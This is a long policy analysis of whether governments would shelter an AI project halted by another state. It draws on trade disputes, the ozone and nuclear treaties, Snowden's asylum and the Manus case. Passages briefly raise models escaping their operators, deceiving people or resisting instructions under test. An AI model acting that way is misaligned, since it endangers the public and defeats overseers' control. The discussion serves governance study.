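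The panel had judged the exemptions by how many tyres they let in. It accepted the Mercosur exemption, which had let in few, and objected to the court orders, which had let in a great many. The appeal judges rejected this method and asked why Brazil had made each exemption. Under their test, discrimination is arbitrary or unjustifiable if the reason for it has no rational connection to the measure's purpose, or works against that purpose. *AB in Tyres and the Chapeau Jurisprudence*, a commentary published in December 2007, noted that the appeal tribunal had not previously made clear that the purpose mattered at this stage.

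Brazil said it granted the exemptions because it had to obey a tribunal and its own courts. The judges agreed that this reason was neither capricious nor random, but it had nothing to do with mosquitoes or fires, and each exemption let in more of the tyres that Brazil wanted to keep out. They noted that Brazil could have defended the ban on health grounds before the Mercosur tribunal but chose not to. By the same reasoning, the limits of export control law would not have justified the nationality test in the American order of June 2026.

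The judges overturned the panel's findings on disguised restriction, which depended on the same counting of tyres, and made no finding of their own. The ruling therefore does not show that Brazil was insincere. A sincere government may have to make exemptions because a court, an ally or a coalition partner insists on them. Insincere governments presumably make exemptions more often, so a foreign observer should count one as some evidence of bad faith, but the Brazilian case suggests that the evidence is weaker than it looks.

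Neither trade case offers a procedure that a host state could use to challenge a halt order. The hormone ruling came 20 months after the WTO set up the American panel, and the Appellate Body lost the ability to hear appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. An order to stop a domestic training run may not restrict trade at all. If it did, the issuing state could invoke the GATT's national security exception, and the United States maintains that each country decides for itself when that exception applies.

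### The bargain over the ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to freeze and then halve production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. China and India did not join, but both sent delegations to a meeting in London in June 1990 where members revised the agreement. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records the discussion.

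Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told the meeting that the agreement's existing members produced and consumed more than 90% of ozone-depleting chemicals, and that two of the industrialising countries outside it had more than a third of the world's people. He evidently meant China and India. They had caused little of the damage but could have cancelled much of the benefit of other countries' cuts by making refrigerators with CFCs for their own populations.

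The record does not show either government disputing the science. India's delegate said the original text discriminated against developing countries. Another developing country complained that its CFC quota forced it to turn investors away, and that poorer countries had to keep their consumption 70% below that of richer ones. Several delegations wanted fair prices for substitute chemicals, and the report notes a concern that a few companies would use environmental protection to make "exorbitant profits". These governments could accept that CFCs were dangerous and still suspect that someone planned to profit from the ban.

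The London meeting offered developing countries money, time and technology. UNEP's *Decision II/8* set up an interim fund to pay "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, in addition to existing aid. These included the extra costs of converting factories, paying for patents and retraining workers to give up CFCs. The fund began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. The United States was to pay a quarter of the initial sum, or about $13.3 million a year. Developing countries held seven of the fourteen seats on the committee that ran the fund, and a contested vote needed a majority of both the developing and the developed members.

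The original agreement had already given most developing countries an extra ten years to comply. edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* explains that they needed the time to find money and introduce new technology. The London meeting kept this grace period but tightened the target to a complete phase-out. CSRwire reported that developed countries later brought their own deadline forward and had stopped using almost all CFCs by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. The revised text made developing countries' capacity to comply depend on the promised money and technology. If these did not arrive, a country could notify the other members, who could not begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to consider the problem.

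The Montreal Protocol also penalised countries that stayed out. Members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They also had to discourage exports of the technology for making and using these chemicals. A country that refused to join would therefore lose suppliers and customers while its neighbours received grants.

Both holdouts changed their position within two years. In London, the Indian delegate said the new text met many of her country's concerns, and the Chinese delegate promised to recommend it to his government. China deposited its documents for joining on 14 June 1991, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). Tolba said the fund would now have to grow to $200 million, although only $12.7 million had arrived. India joined on 19 June 1992, according to Chronicle India's *Ratification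 of Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol*.

Money seems to have mattered a great deal. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, conclude that the fund played a key role in persuading China to ratify and comply. They also credit China's wish to appear responsible and the ambition of the Chinese agency that would gain authority by carrying out the agreement. But the fund does not fully explain China's decision, because the evidence of ozone loss had become stronger since 1987 and the ban on imports from non-members was already in force, with the export ban still to come.

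In terms of the shelter model, the negotiators left the probability of danger to the scientists and changed countries' incentives to join. The fund reduced what a country would gain by staying out, and the trade bans increased what it would lose. This approach would be most useful with a government that accepts that the danger is real but ranks development above it.

The donors kept paying into the Multilateral Fund, which says its budget rose to $510 million for 1994–1996. In 2023 governments agreed on about $1 billion for the next three years, the largest sum until then, according to Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund*. In May 2026 the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel was working out how much the fund would need for 2027–2029, as its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) shows. By 2011 developing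 countries had cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by more than 87%, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012).

Even at the time, one major potential contributor warned in London that the Montreal Protocol's fund should not set a precedent for other issues. Pfluger (2010) reached a similar conclusion in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, based on China's and India's reasons for ratifying.

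The ozone agreement would be an even less reliable template for AI. Developing countries could keep refrigeration because manufacturers could offer other chemicals, but a host that turned away a frontier project might have no substitute for the capability it was giving up. Negotiators could also estimate the cost of converting a factory, while nobody can say with much confidence what a half-trained model would have been worth if finished.

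### India and the nuclear treaty

The ozone agreement set the same limit for all countries but gave developing countries more time to reach it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, set different limits for different states. It recognises only the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty protects their right to civil nuclear technology, and all members commit to negotiating in good faith towards disarmament, without a deadline.

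The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date was especially hard for India to accept. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. India took part in the negotiations but refused to sign. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974, calling the test peaceful, and openly tested weapons in May 1998.

Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended India's 1998 nuclear tests later that year in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an essay in the American journal Foreign Affairs. He argued that the nuclear powers and their allies still relied on nuclear weapons for their own security while telling India that it did not need them. India bordered China and Pakistan and had no such protection. In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had extended it indefinitely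 and without conditions, which Singh thought made the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent. He wanted either disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone, and he called the existing arrangement apartheid because it let only some states rely on nuclear weapons for their security.

India objected to who was allowed to have nuclear weapons. Singh did not claim that the weapons were harmless, and Indian governments had campaigned for decades to abolish them. India's belief that they were so destructive was also part of why it wanted them, since they could deter a stronger neighbour.

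Defenders of the treaty can concede that it is unequal but argue that limiting the number of nuclear states makes everyone safer. Each new arsenal brings more opportunities for accident, theft and miscalculation, and neighbouring countries may decide that they need weapons too. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is not the only reason, because American promises of protection probably also dissuaded several allies. Still, most countries evidently preferred an unequal treaty to leaving their neighbours free to build bombs too.

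Later events in South Asia give the reply some support. Pakistan carried out its own tests on 28 May 1998, fifteen days after India's last one, and the two countries fought a limited war the following year. But Pakistan had been preparing for years, so India's tests may have exposed an existing danger more than they created a new one.

The reply supports having few nuclear states better than it supports having these particular five. An Indian official could accept everything in it about accidents and miscalculation and conclude that Britain or France should disarm first. A host state could respond similarly to a country that ordered a halt to one project while letting the laboratories it favoured continue. The host might agree that fewer frontier projects would be safer and still ask why the remaining ones should all be in the issuing state.

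India also outlasted the penalties. The United States imposed sanctions after the 1998 tests but had lifted most of them by the end of 2001. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology, whose group had formed in response to India's 1974 test, agreed to trade with India even though it had never signed the treaty.

The comparison with AI fails for loss-of-control risk. A nuclear weapon normally stays under its owner's control, so India could expect its arsenal to frighten other countries more than its own citizens. If a halted model could escape its operators, the host would be among the first to suffer, and owning the model would not protect it. Singh's argument would therefore appeal most to officials who hold the dominance doctrine and think of advanced AI as a weapon. Officials who hold the extinction doctrine would find the ozone layer a better comparison, because damage to it hurts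 everyone.

### Comparing the four cases

| Restriction | Evidence of danger | Equal treatment | Compensation | Visible harm | Response of affected states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EC hormone ban** | Most studies found proper use safe | Applied to European farmers too | None | Judges had no evidence of illness from treated meat | The United States and Canada won their case, then retaliated |
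| **Brazilian tyre ban** | Judges accepted it | Exemptions for Mercosur and, by court order, for Brazilian companies | None | Tyre fires and mosquito-borne disease | The EC challenged the exemptions and won |
| **Montreal Protocol** | Broad scientific agreement by 1990 | Later deadlines for developing countries | $160 million at first, with more for new members | Measured loss of ozone | China joined in 1991 and India in 1992 |
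| **Nuclear treaty** | Nobody disputed it | Five states may keep their weapons | Civil technology and a promise to negotiate disarmament | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | India refused to join and built weapons |

India did not cooperate on nuclear weapons despite good evidence of their danger, including photographs of Hiroshima that had made the harm plain to everyone. The EC's ban applied equally to its own farmers, but two allies still retaliated. The ozone agreement succeeded with a combination of strong evidence, visible damage, generous deadlines, grants and trade penalties. Because there was only one success and the cases differed in so many ways, we cannot tell which of these a restriction could do without.

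Governments also disagreed about what counted as equal treatment. India called the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone discriminatory, even though it already gave most developing countries ten extra years to comply. India eventually accepted a common goal with easier terms for countries that had done less of the damage. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, gave easier terms to the states that already had nuclear weapons.

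Compensation can spread the danger it is supposed to contain. The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An ozone fund that pays for a new refrigerator factory carries no comparable risk. Chinese specialists and several developing countries want chips and computing power as a sign of good faith on AI, and supplying these would carry a risk more like the reactor's.

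All four disputes moved far more slowly than a decision about shelter would. China took almost four years to join the ozone agreement and India almost five. The delay did limited harm because CFCs damage the ozone layer gradually. Tolba told the London meeting that the hole over Antarctica would take 80 years to close even if all production of ozone-depleting chemicals stopped immediately. A host with only weeks to decide could not negotiate a fund.

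The larger difference is how far experts agree. By 1990 meteorologists had measured ozone loss over several continents, and delegates in London generally accepted that the data left no doubt about the danger. Physicists agreed that nuclear weapons would explode. Experts on AI disagree widely about whether anyone will lose control of a frontier system, and no accident on the scale they fear has happened yet. The hormone dispute is the closest match, because there too a government wanted to act before anyone could identify a victim. The judges accepted that divided scientific opinion could justify a restriction, but they also wanted research on the specific danger. Studies showing that AI models sometimes deceive people would probably be too general, as the cancer research was, but tests on the halted model itself might be enough.

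The states in these four cases were also asked to give up something of their own, such as beef exports, cheap refrigerants or a weapon. Under a halt order, the first and largest loss falls on a laboratory in the issuing state. The host gives up only an opportunity it has just gained, so it may resent the order less than India resented the nuclear treaty, but it may also see more to gain from ignoring it.

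## When doubt about an order becomes willingness to shelter

A government that distrusts a halt order may still refuse to shelter the project. It can easily call the order protectionist, but admitting the project means finding chips and electricity for it and defending the decision to the issuing state. Before admitting it, a government would usually want some public sympathy for the project's leaders, a legal or moral justification it could state openly, a benefit for itself, and confidence that it could withstand retaliation.

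### From distrust to admission

Public sympathy makes shelter easier for an elected government to defend. But voters may never sympathize, because they could see the laboratory's founders as rich people evading a safety rule, or could fear the model. They could also sympathize with the researchers but not with their work. In that case, they might support residence permits to keep the researchers out of a foreign prison, but not a data center to continue the project.

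Officials need a justification they can repeat in court and to other governments. Dual criminality would often give them a reason to refuse extradition, and the BRICS statement at Rio would give them a reason to let the work continue. Refugee law would be less useful. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution on grounds such as religion or political opinion, and an order to stop a training run is ordinarily regulation, even if the issuing state later prosecutes those who defy it. Most governments could probably find some justification, but they would have more difficulty if independent judges examined it or if they had asked other states to respect similar orders.

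Sheltering a project may benefit the host less than officials first expect. A team without enough chips cannot finish its model, and the host might get most of the value by hiring a few of the researchers. The issuing state can also offer the host more than the laboratory can. A government that wants computing power, for example, might gain more by asking that state for chips in return for refusing shelter.

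Fear of retaliation would probably deter more governments from sheltering a project than anything else on the list. A state whose banks, army or data centers depend on the issuing state has more to lose than one already under heavy sanctions. Neither knows which threats the issuing state would carry out.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government already distrusts the order. It has a 70% chance of finding enough public sympathy, then a 90% chance of finding a justification, a 50% chance of seeing a sufficient benefit and a 30% chance of accepting the retaliation. Multiplying the four gives about a 9% chance that it shelters the project. If the government could ignore public opinion, the chance would be 13.5%. If it needed sympathy but had a 90% chance of accepting retaliation, perhaps because it was already under sanctions, the chance would be about 28%.

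### Edward Snowden's flight

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists secret documents about American surveillance. Many people abroad admired him and doubted the US government's reasons for pursuing him, so his search for asylum is a fair test of how much sympathy helps someone get shelter.

Edward Snowden was in Hong Kong, a Chinese territory with its own courts, when the United States asked for his arrest. On 23 June he flew to Moscow. The HKSAR Government (2013) said that day that the American documents did not fully meet the requirements of Hong Kong law and that it therefore had no legal basis to stop him from leaving.

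Rimsky Yuen, the territory's secretary for justice, gave a fuller account two days later in the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *SJ speaks on Snowden case (English translation)* (2013). The American documents had arrived on 15 June with three charges, two of disclosing secret information and one of theft. Yuen's department asked which offences in the 1996 surrender agreement the disclosure charges matched, and what evidence the Americans would use. It also asked for Snowden's passport number and noted that the diplomatic note gave his middle name as James, while Hong Kong's immigration record had Joseph. The department sent its questions on Friday 21 June, and Snowden left that Sunday, before Washington had replied.

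The same letter included a question about reports that US agencies had hacked computers in Hong Kong. Yuen said his department would consider the answer when deciding whether the charges were political, in which case Hong Kong could not surrender Snowden. The department's view of American motives was therefore a formal part of the legal decision. But Snowden left before the department had to form a view, and it ultimately justified its handling of the case by citing incomplete paperwork.

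American officials complained that Hong Kong was "simply trying to create a pretext", according to The Independent's *US authorities got NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden's middle name wrong* (2013). The US Justice Department also denied that its paperwork was to blame, South China Morning Post's *HK says US got Snowden's middle name wrong* reports. Yuen insisted that nobody had delayed deliberately. The Christian Science Monitor's *On a technicality, Hong Kong and China extradite themselves from Snowden* describes strong local suspicion that the authorities had given Snowden time to leave, and notes that his departure rid both Hong Kong and Beijing of an awkward problem. By letting him go, the authorities avoided both handing over a popular man and fighting Washington over him in court. That explains their conduct better than any view of American motives. A government approached by a halted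 AI team might similarly let the team's members pass through without sheltering the project.

Russia kept Snowden in the transit area of a Moscow airport for 39 days after the United States cancelled his passport, and on 1 August granted him temporary asylum for a year. President Vladimir Putin had said in early July that Snowden could stay only if he stopped harming American interests, which suggests that Putin wanted to limit the damage to relations. Rivalry explains the decision better than distrust alone, because Russian officials had distrusted Washington for years and still hesitated in June before admitting him in August. The lack of an extradition treaty and the difficulty of sending him anywhere else also contributed. The following week, President Barack Obama cancelled a planned summit with Putin, with the White House citing the asylum among other disagreements.

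Three Latin American governments offered Snowden asylum after an insult to one of their presidents. Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, hinted on Russian television on 1 July that he might grant asylum. The next day, as he flew home from Moscow, his plane made an unexpected landing in Vienna. Bolivia said that France, Spain and Italy had refused it passage, apparently because they suspected Snowden was aboard. By 6 July Venezuela, Nicaragua and Bolivia had all offered asylum, and Morales called his offer a protest. The incident gave these governments a grievance of their own without adding to what they knew about the charges against Snowden.

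Their offers also risked little while Snowden was stuck in Moscow. A Russian news agency had expected him to fly on to Cuba and Venezuela, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Snowden leaves Hong Kong; final destination unclear* (2013), but he never did. Ecuador gave up its American trade preferences in late June so that Washington could not threaten to withdraw them. Days later, President Rafael Correa took a call from the US vice-president, Joe Biden, and then said that Snowden's next move was up to Russia.

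| Government | Conduct | Stated position | View of US motives | Rivalry or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Let him leave | American papers were incomplete | Asked whether the charges were political but never decided | Avoided a choice between Washington and his supporters |
| Russia | Granted a year's asylum after 39 days | He must stop harming American interests | Distrust of long standing | Rivalry with the United States; lost a summit |
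| Venezuela, Nicaragua and Bolivia | Offered asylum | Protection from persecution; in Bolivia's case also a protest | Openly hostile | Rivalry, and little cost unless he arrived |

Sympathy for Snowden did not determine which state sheltered him. American surveillance had angered the German public, yet Germany turned down his request at the start of July. Russia, where public opinion constrained the government least, took him in. All the governments in the table had some doubt about American motives, but they behaved quite differently, so doubt cannot explain the differences.

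Snowden's case differs from an AI team's in both the danger and the benefit to the host. Journalists already had copies of his documents, any harm from them would fall mainly on the United States, and he needed only somewhere to live. A half-trained model that might escape its operators would endanger the host itself, so a government willing to shelter Snowden might well refuse an AI team. But the team would also offer the host much more than a propaganda victory over Washington. Snowden's case is therefore better evidence about sympathy and fear of retaliation than about how a host would weigh a project's benefit against its danger.

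### Manus and the reach of a home government

Singapore had to decide what to say when China claimed authority over Manus, an AI agent company that had moved there, and stopped Meta from buying it. The dispute did not involve a halt order.

According to Caixin's *新加坡谈Manus* (2026), Manus transferred its core team and closed its Chinese operating business to avoid a US Treasury investigation into an investment by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. Meta then agreed to pay about $2 billion for the company.

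Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus in April 2026 under rules for reviewing foreign investment that took effect in 2021. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, writes that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under those rules. Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* translates commentary by state-affiliated media that explains the reasoning. Even if a company is registered abroad, reviewers consider where its technology, staff and data came from. Manus's all came from China, so the purchase still counted as foreign investment in China. A lawyer quoted in the commentary, Shen Ziying, said the companies should have filed for review because Meta would gain "actual control" of key technology, but neither had done so. The commentary said the motive was national security, and in the same passage accused "certain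 countries" of using security reviews to hold back other countries' AI industries.

Singapore's government at first treated the sale as a domestic matter. When a member of parliament asked about it in February, the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on review on local AI start-up Manus' acquisition* (2026) described the country's voluntary system for notifying mergers. On 6 July, Chee Hong Tat, the national development minister, made the government's first direct comment on China's decision. According to Caixin, he said that nobody had broken Singaporean law, so the government had not needed to speak, and that Singapore respected the national security considerations of both China and the United States.

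In public, Singapore accepted China's account of its motive and did not suggest protectionism. That is weak evidence of what ministers thought in private, since a small trading state has good reason to be polite to both powers. Chee's next point is more useful for predicting how Singapore would treat a defector. He said that the home government, not Singapore, decides on national security grounds whether a technology company may leave for Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). If Singapore applied that rule to a halted laboratory, it would turn the laboratory away without judging the danger or the issuing state's sincerity.

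Singapore might not apply the rule so strictly. It had let Manus stay, and in August the deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told parliament that a foreign state would breach Singapore's sovereignty if it enforced its laws there without consent. His answer, published by the Ministry of Trade and Industry as *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach* (2026), does not name Manus. It also says that Singapore helps foreign investigators where its own laws allow.

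China undid the sale without having to enforce anything in Singapore, which stayed neutral. Its decision bound the parties to unwind the deal, and it had restricted the founders' travel while they were in China. Manus announced in August that it would leave Meta and operate independently, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). By early December China had lifted the travel limits, and Manus had raised more than $500 million from investors including the Chinese company Tencent, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026). Manus still had more than a hundred employees in Singapore, but it was also hiring in Beijing and developing a product for the Chinese market. A neutral host could offer equally little protection to a halted team with colleagues, investors or customers in the state that issued the order.

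### Beliefs about power and control

Singapore could stay neutral over Manus partly because nobody claimed the company's product might be catastrophic. The host of a frontier project would have to consider how powerful the finished system would be and whether anyone could control it. Officials who say they "take AI seriously" may have only one of these questions in mind.

| | Thinks operators can control the system | Fears loss of control |
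|---|---|---|
| **Thinks the system would be very powerful** | Has the strongest reason to shelter, because it expects to gain a great capability and keep it | May refuse, or may admit the project in order to supervise it |
| **Thinks its power would be modest** | Treats the project as an ordinary foreign investment and shelters it if penalties are small | Sees an unreliable product and probably refuses, without much alarm |

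Belief in AI's power can therefore make a government more willing to defy an order. If officials in the earlier illustration thought the system was powerful enough to raise the benefit from 20 to 60, the shelter threshold would rise from 15% to 55%. A more powerful system could also do more damage, but even if the loss doubled to 200, the threshold would be 27.5%, still above the original 15%. If the issuing state warned only about how much the halted model could do, the host might want it more.

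A government that fears loss of control can easily decide to refuse a project if its refusal would end it. The decision is harder if it expects the laboratory to find another host with fewer precautions. Suppose it puts the chance of an accident at 50% under its own supervision and 60% elsewhere, and expects to suffer the same loss wherever the accident happens. With a benefit of 20, penalties of 5 and a loss of 100, admitting the project leaves it 35 points worse off on average. Refusing leaves it worse off by 60 points multiplied by the chance that another country accepts. It should admit the project if that chance is above about 58%. If the benefit were 40, the threshold would fall to 25%. Several governments that all wanted the project stopped could end up competing to host it, because each expected another to accept it.

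This reasoning assumes that the host can supervise a frontier model, and few governments have the engineers to do it. A government that mainly wants the capability could also use the reasoning as a respectable excuse. A host that meant to supervise the model would keep the training run paused while its engineers tested it, and would have little reason to object to outside inspectors watching. If a host restarted the run at once under its defence ministry, its claim to be supervising would be hard to believe.

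### Whether interests decide and beliefs supply the excuse

A sceptic could say that beliefs matter less than this suggests, because a government first decides whether it wants the project and then adopts whatever opinion of the order suits that decision. Snowden's case partly supports this objection, since rivalry and the consequences of sheltering him explained the governments' conduct better than their opinions of American motives did. A host could also find a scientist to support either view of the danger. Officials need not be lying, because people often come to believe what is convenient.

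But a government cannot work out its interest in a frontier project without beliefs about what the project would do. Russia's leaders could estimate the consequences of admitting one man with a laptop. Leaders who thought a model might escape and kill their own citizens would have no interest in finishing it, however much they disliked the issuing state, and they could not work out from their interests whether that fear was justified. The objection is more persuasive when applied to beliefs about the issuing state's motive. A host that put the danger at 1% would shelter the project at any level of trust, as in the earlier example, so an accusation of protectionism would change only the wording of its announcement.

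An observer could try to separate the two explanations by checking whether a state treats similar orders from a friend and a rival differently. Different treatment would be limited evidence that interests led the decision, because a state led by its beliefs would also trust its friend more. Suppose an interest-led government would treat the orders differently in 80% of cases and a belief-led one in 60%. An observer who began with even odds and then saw different treatment should put the chance that interests led the government at only 57%. If both orders came with test results that the host's engineers had reproduced, a belief-led government would have much less reason to distinguish between them. If its rate fell to 10% while the interest-led government's stayed at 80%, the observer's figure would rise to 89%. The observer would still have to check that the two projects were about equally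 valuable and that the friend and the rival had threatened similar penalties.

Singapore offers a partial comparison, because it has had to respond to American as well as Chinese restrictions. In April 2026, after an American indictment over AI technology diverted to China, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said that the country does not enforce other countries' export controls, but does not condone companies that use their link with Singapore to evade them (*Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026). In November Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore could help the United States check how companies there use AI chips (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). A few days later, in Beijing, he called evasion of the American controls a "real concern". He offered to share information, but said that Singapore could not enforce the rules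 for Washington, particularly in other countries (Yew, *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*, 2026).

Singapore spoke respectfully of both powers' security concerns but publicly offered more practical help to the United States. Its interests could explain the difference, since Wong also said that his priority was to secure advanced chips for Singapore's own needs and that good relations with Washington would help. The measures themselves could also explain it, because American officials needed information about chips in Singaporean data centers, while China could act through Manus's founders and the parties to the sale. These statements therefore do not show whether Singapore thought one government more sincere than the other.

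A host's doubts would be more believable if it had nothing to gain by voicing them. A government that had called loss-of-control risk exaggerated for years before the laboratory offered it a model would be more believable than one that first said so afterward. An accusation that the issuing state was being protectionist would also be more believable from a government that did not want the project.

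The host's response to new evidence would reveal more. If engineers found that the model resisted instructions and the host then gave up a valuable project, beliefs about danger evidently influenced the decision. If the host carried on, it might be following its interests or believe that its own people could fix the fault. Observers could tell which by looking at how the same government treated a domestic model that failed the same test.

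## What could make a halt order credible to a doubtful state

An issuing state can do little to make a halted project less valuable to a foreign government, but it can make its order harder to dismiss. It can make a sacrifice that a bluffing state would be unlikely to make, or let the host examine the danger for itself. Most of these measures need preparation, so the options depend largely on what governments had already set up by December 2026.

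### Stopping comparable projects at home

A state accused of protectionism could halt its own comparable projects along with the one whose developers want to leave. A halt meant to help a favoured laboratory would then fail, and one meant to keep the state ahead of a rival would stop it from adding to its lead. The host would learn that the issuing government believes its own warning, though not that the warning is correct.

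This would be very expensive for the United States. In an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, former Treasury official Connor Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US output in 2027. AI shares fell in September after company leaders merely called for a slowdown.

A government could defeat the measure by closing its commercial laboratories while secretly letting one military project continue, or by defining "comparable" so that it just excluded a favoured company. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes one possible check. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so companies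 keep their secrets. But the method works only on chips the auditor knows about, and a host would want some say in choosing the auditor.

### The dispute over a unilateral pause

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic disagree about whether the United States should stop its own laboratories before China agrees to do the same. In September, Amodei asked for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

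Amodei rejects a pause because of China, but he does not think China justifies continuing at full speed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.

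Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project a day later in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate. If talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing.

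On credibility alone, Lifland has the better argument. A pause across the whole American industry would sacrifice the advantage that Chinese officials suspect Washington of protecting. The voluntary steps Anthropic has announced give up much less. They include an experimental 14-day waiting period and a six-week delay to one pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training. Lifland estimates that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. An insincere company could easily accept that. Amodei also still wants export controls on chips, a position that drew Chinese objections to his September essay.

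A pause would still be an ambiguous signal. Because Lifland's plan allows the United States to resume, Chinese officials could treat the pause as a bargaining tactic, or use it to catch up while their diplomats talked. Amodei's worry about who would build AI first is strongest in that case. There is some evidence that a company can slow down alone. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had done so before and would again. The same week, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. If his government then ordered a general pause, the reversal would surprise its rivals and might persuade some of them that Washington had learned something alarming.

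### Showing the evidence

Published test results can address a host's doubt about whether the danger is real, because they bear directly on it. If the issuing state had invented the danger, it would have no real results to publish, and a competent foreign laboratory might expose fabricated ones. Publication also helps if the host thinks the issuing state is honest but easily alarmed, because the host's own engineers can judge whether the alarm was reasonable.

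Foreign officials already have some evidence that does not rely on Washington's word. After the attack on Hugging Face in the summer, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published a postmortem, which the Council on Foreign Relations recommends as the full account. But the postmortem describes an incident that had already happened, whereas a halt order for an unfinished model would have to be based on tests.

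The most convincing evidence may be too dangerous to publish. If a model can show people how to make a pathogen or break into banking systems, publishing a full demonstration would spread that knowledge. The issuing state could instead invite a few of the host's engineers to watch tests of the model, with the dangerous details withheld. But the issuing state could then more easily select what the engineers saw, and the host's ministers could not show the evidence to their own public. A government with no real evidence could also claim that its evidence was too sensitive to share.

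Even honest engineers may disagree about what the tests mean. Amodei wants governments to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports that power but thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A host state could therefore accept all the evidence as genuine and still conclude that the project should continue.

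International scientific assessments can reduce such disagreements before an order arrives. The International AI Safety Report appears regularly, and the UN has a scientific panel on AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chaired the panel, told the Security Council in September that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control", Roytburg reports. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University recommends structuring talks between China and the United States around the safety report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks). At least one Chinese specialist who works on those talks therefore accepts the report's vocabulary.

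These assessments cover AI in general, so they would not tell a host whether a particular model was dangerous. They could still change its decision by changing its initial estimate of the danger. In the earlier illustration, raising a trusting host's initial estimate from 1% to 5% was enough to make it refuse shelter. A scientific report that had this effect would influence the host more than most signals about motive.

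### Letting outside experts inspect

An issuing state that admits independent inspectors gives up control over what they conclude. If its order were insincere, it would risk a report that the model was harmless. Inspection therefore addresses the host's doubts about both the danger and the issuing state's motive, provided that the host trusts the inspectors.

Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators it promised in September, and Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company. But the arrangement was designed to check a company's safety practices for the public and the home government. Wagman objects that evaluators inside companies solve the problem within a laboratory but not between rival states. A foreign ministry would ask who had chosen the evaluators and whether they were free to speak to it.

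Britain has offered something closer to what a host would need. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, opened the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The institute tested Fable 5 before launch and could help a government that has no engineers able to test a frontier model. In September, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham hoped other states would see Britain as an honest broker, but Chinese or Russian officials might see it as a close American ally instead.

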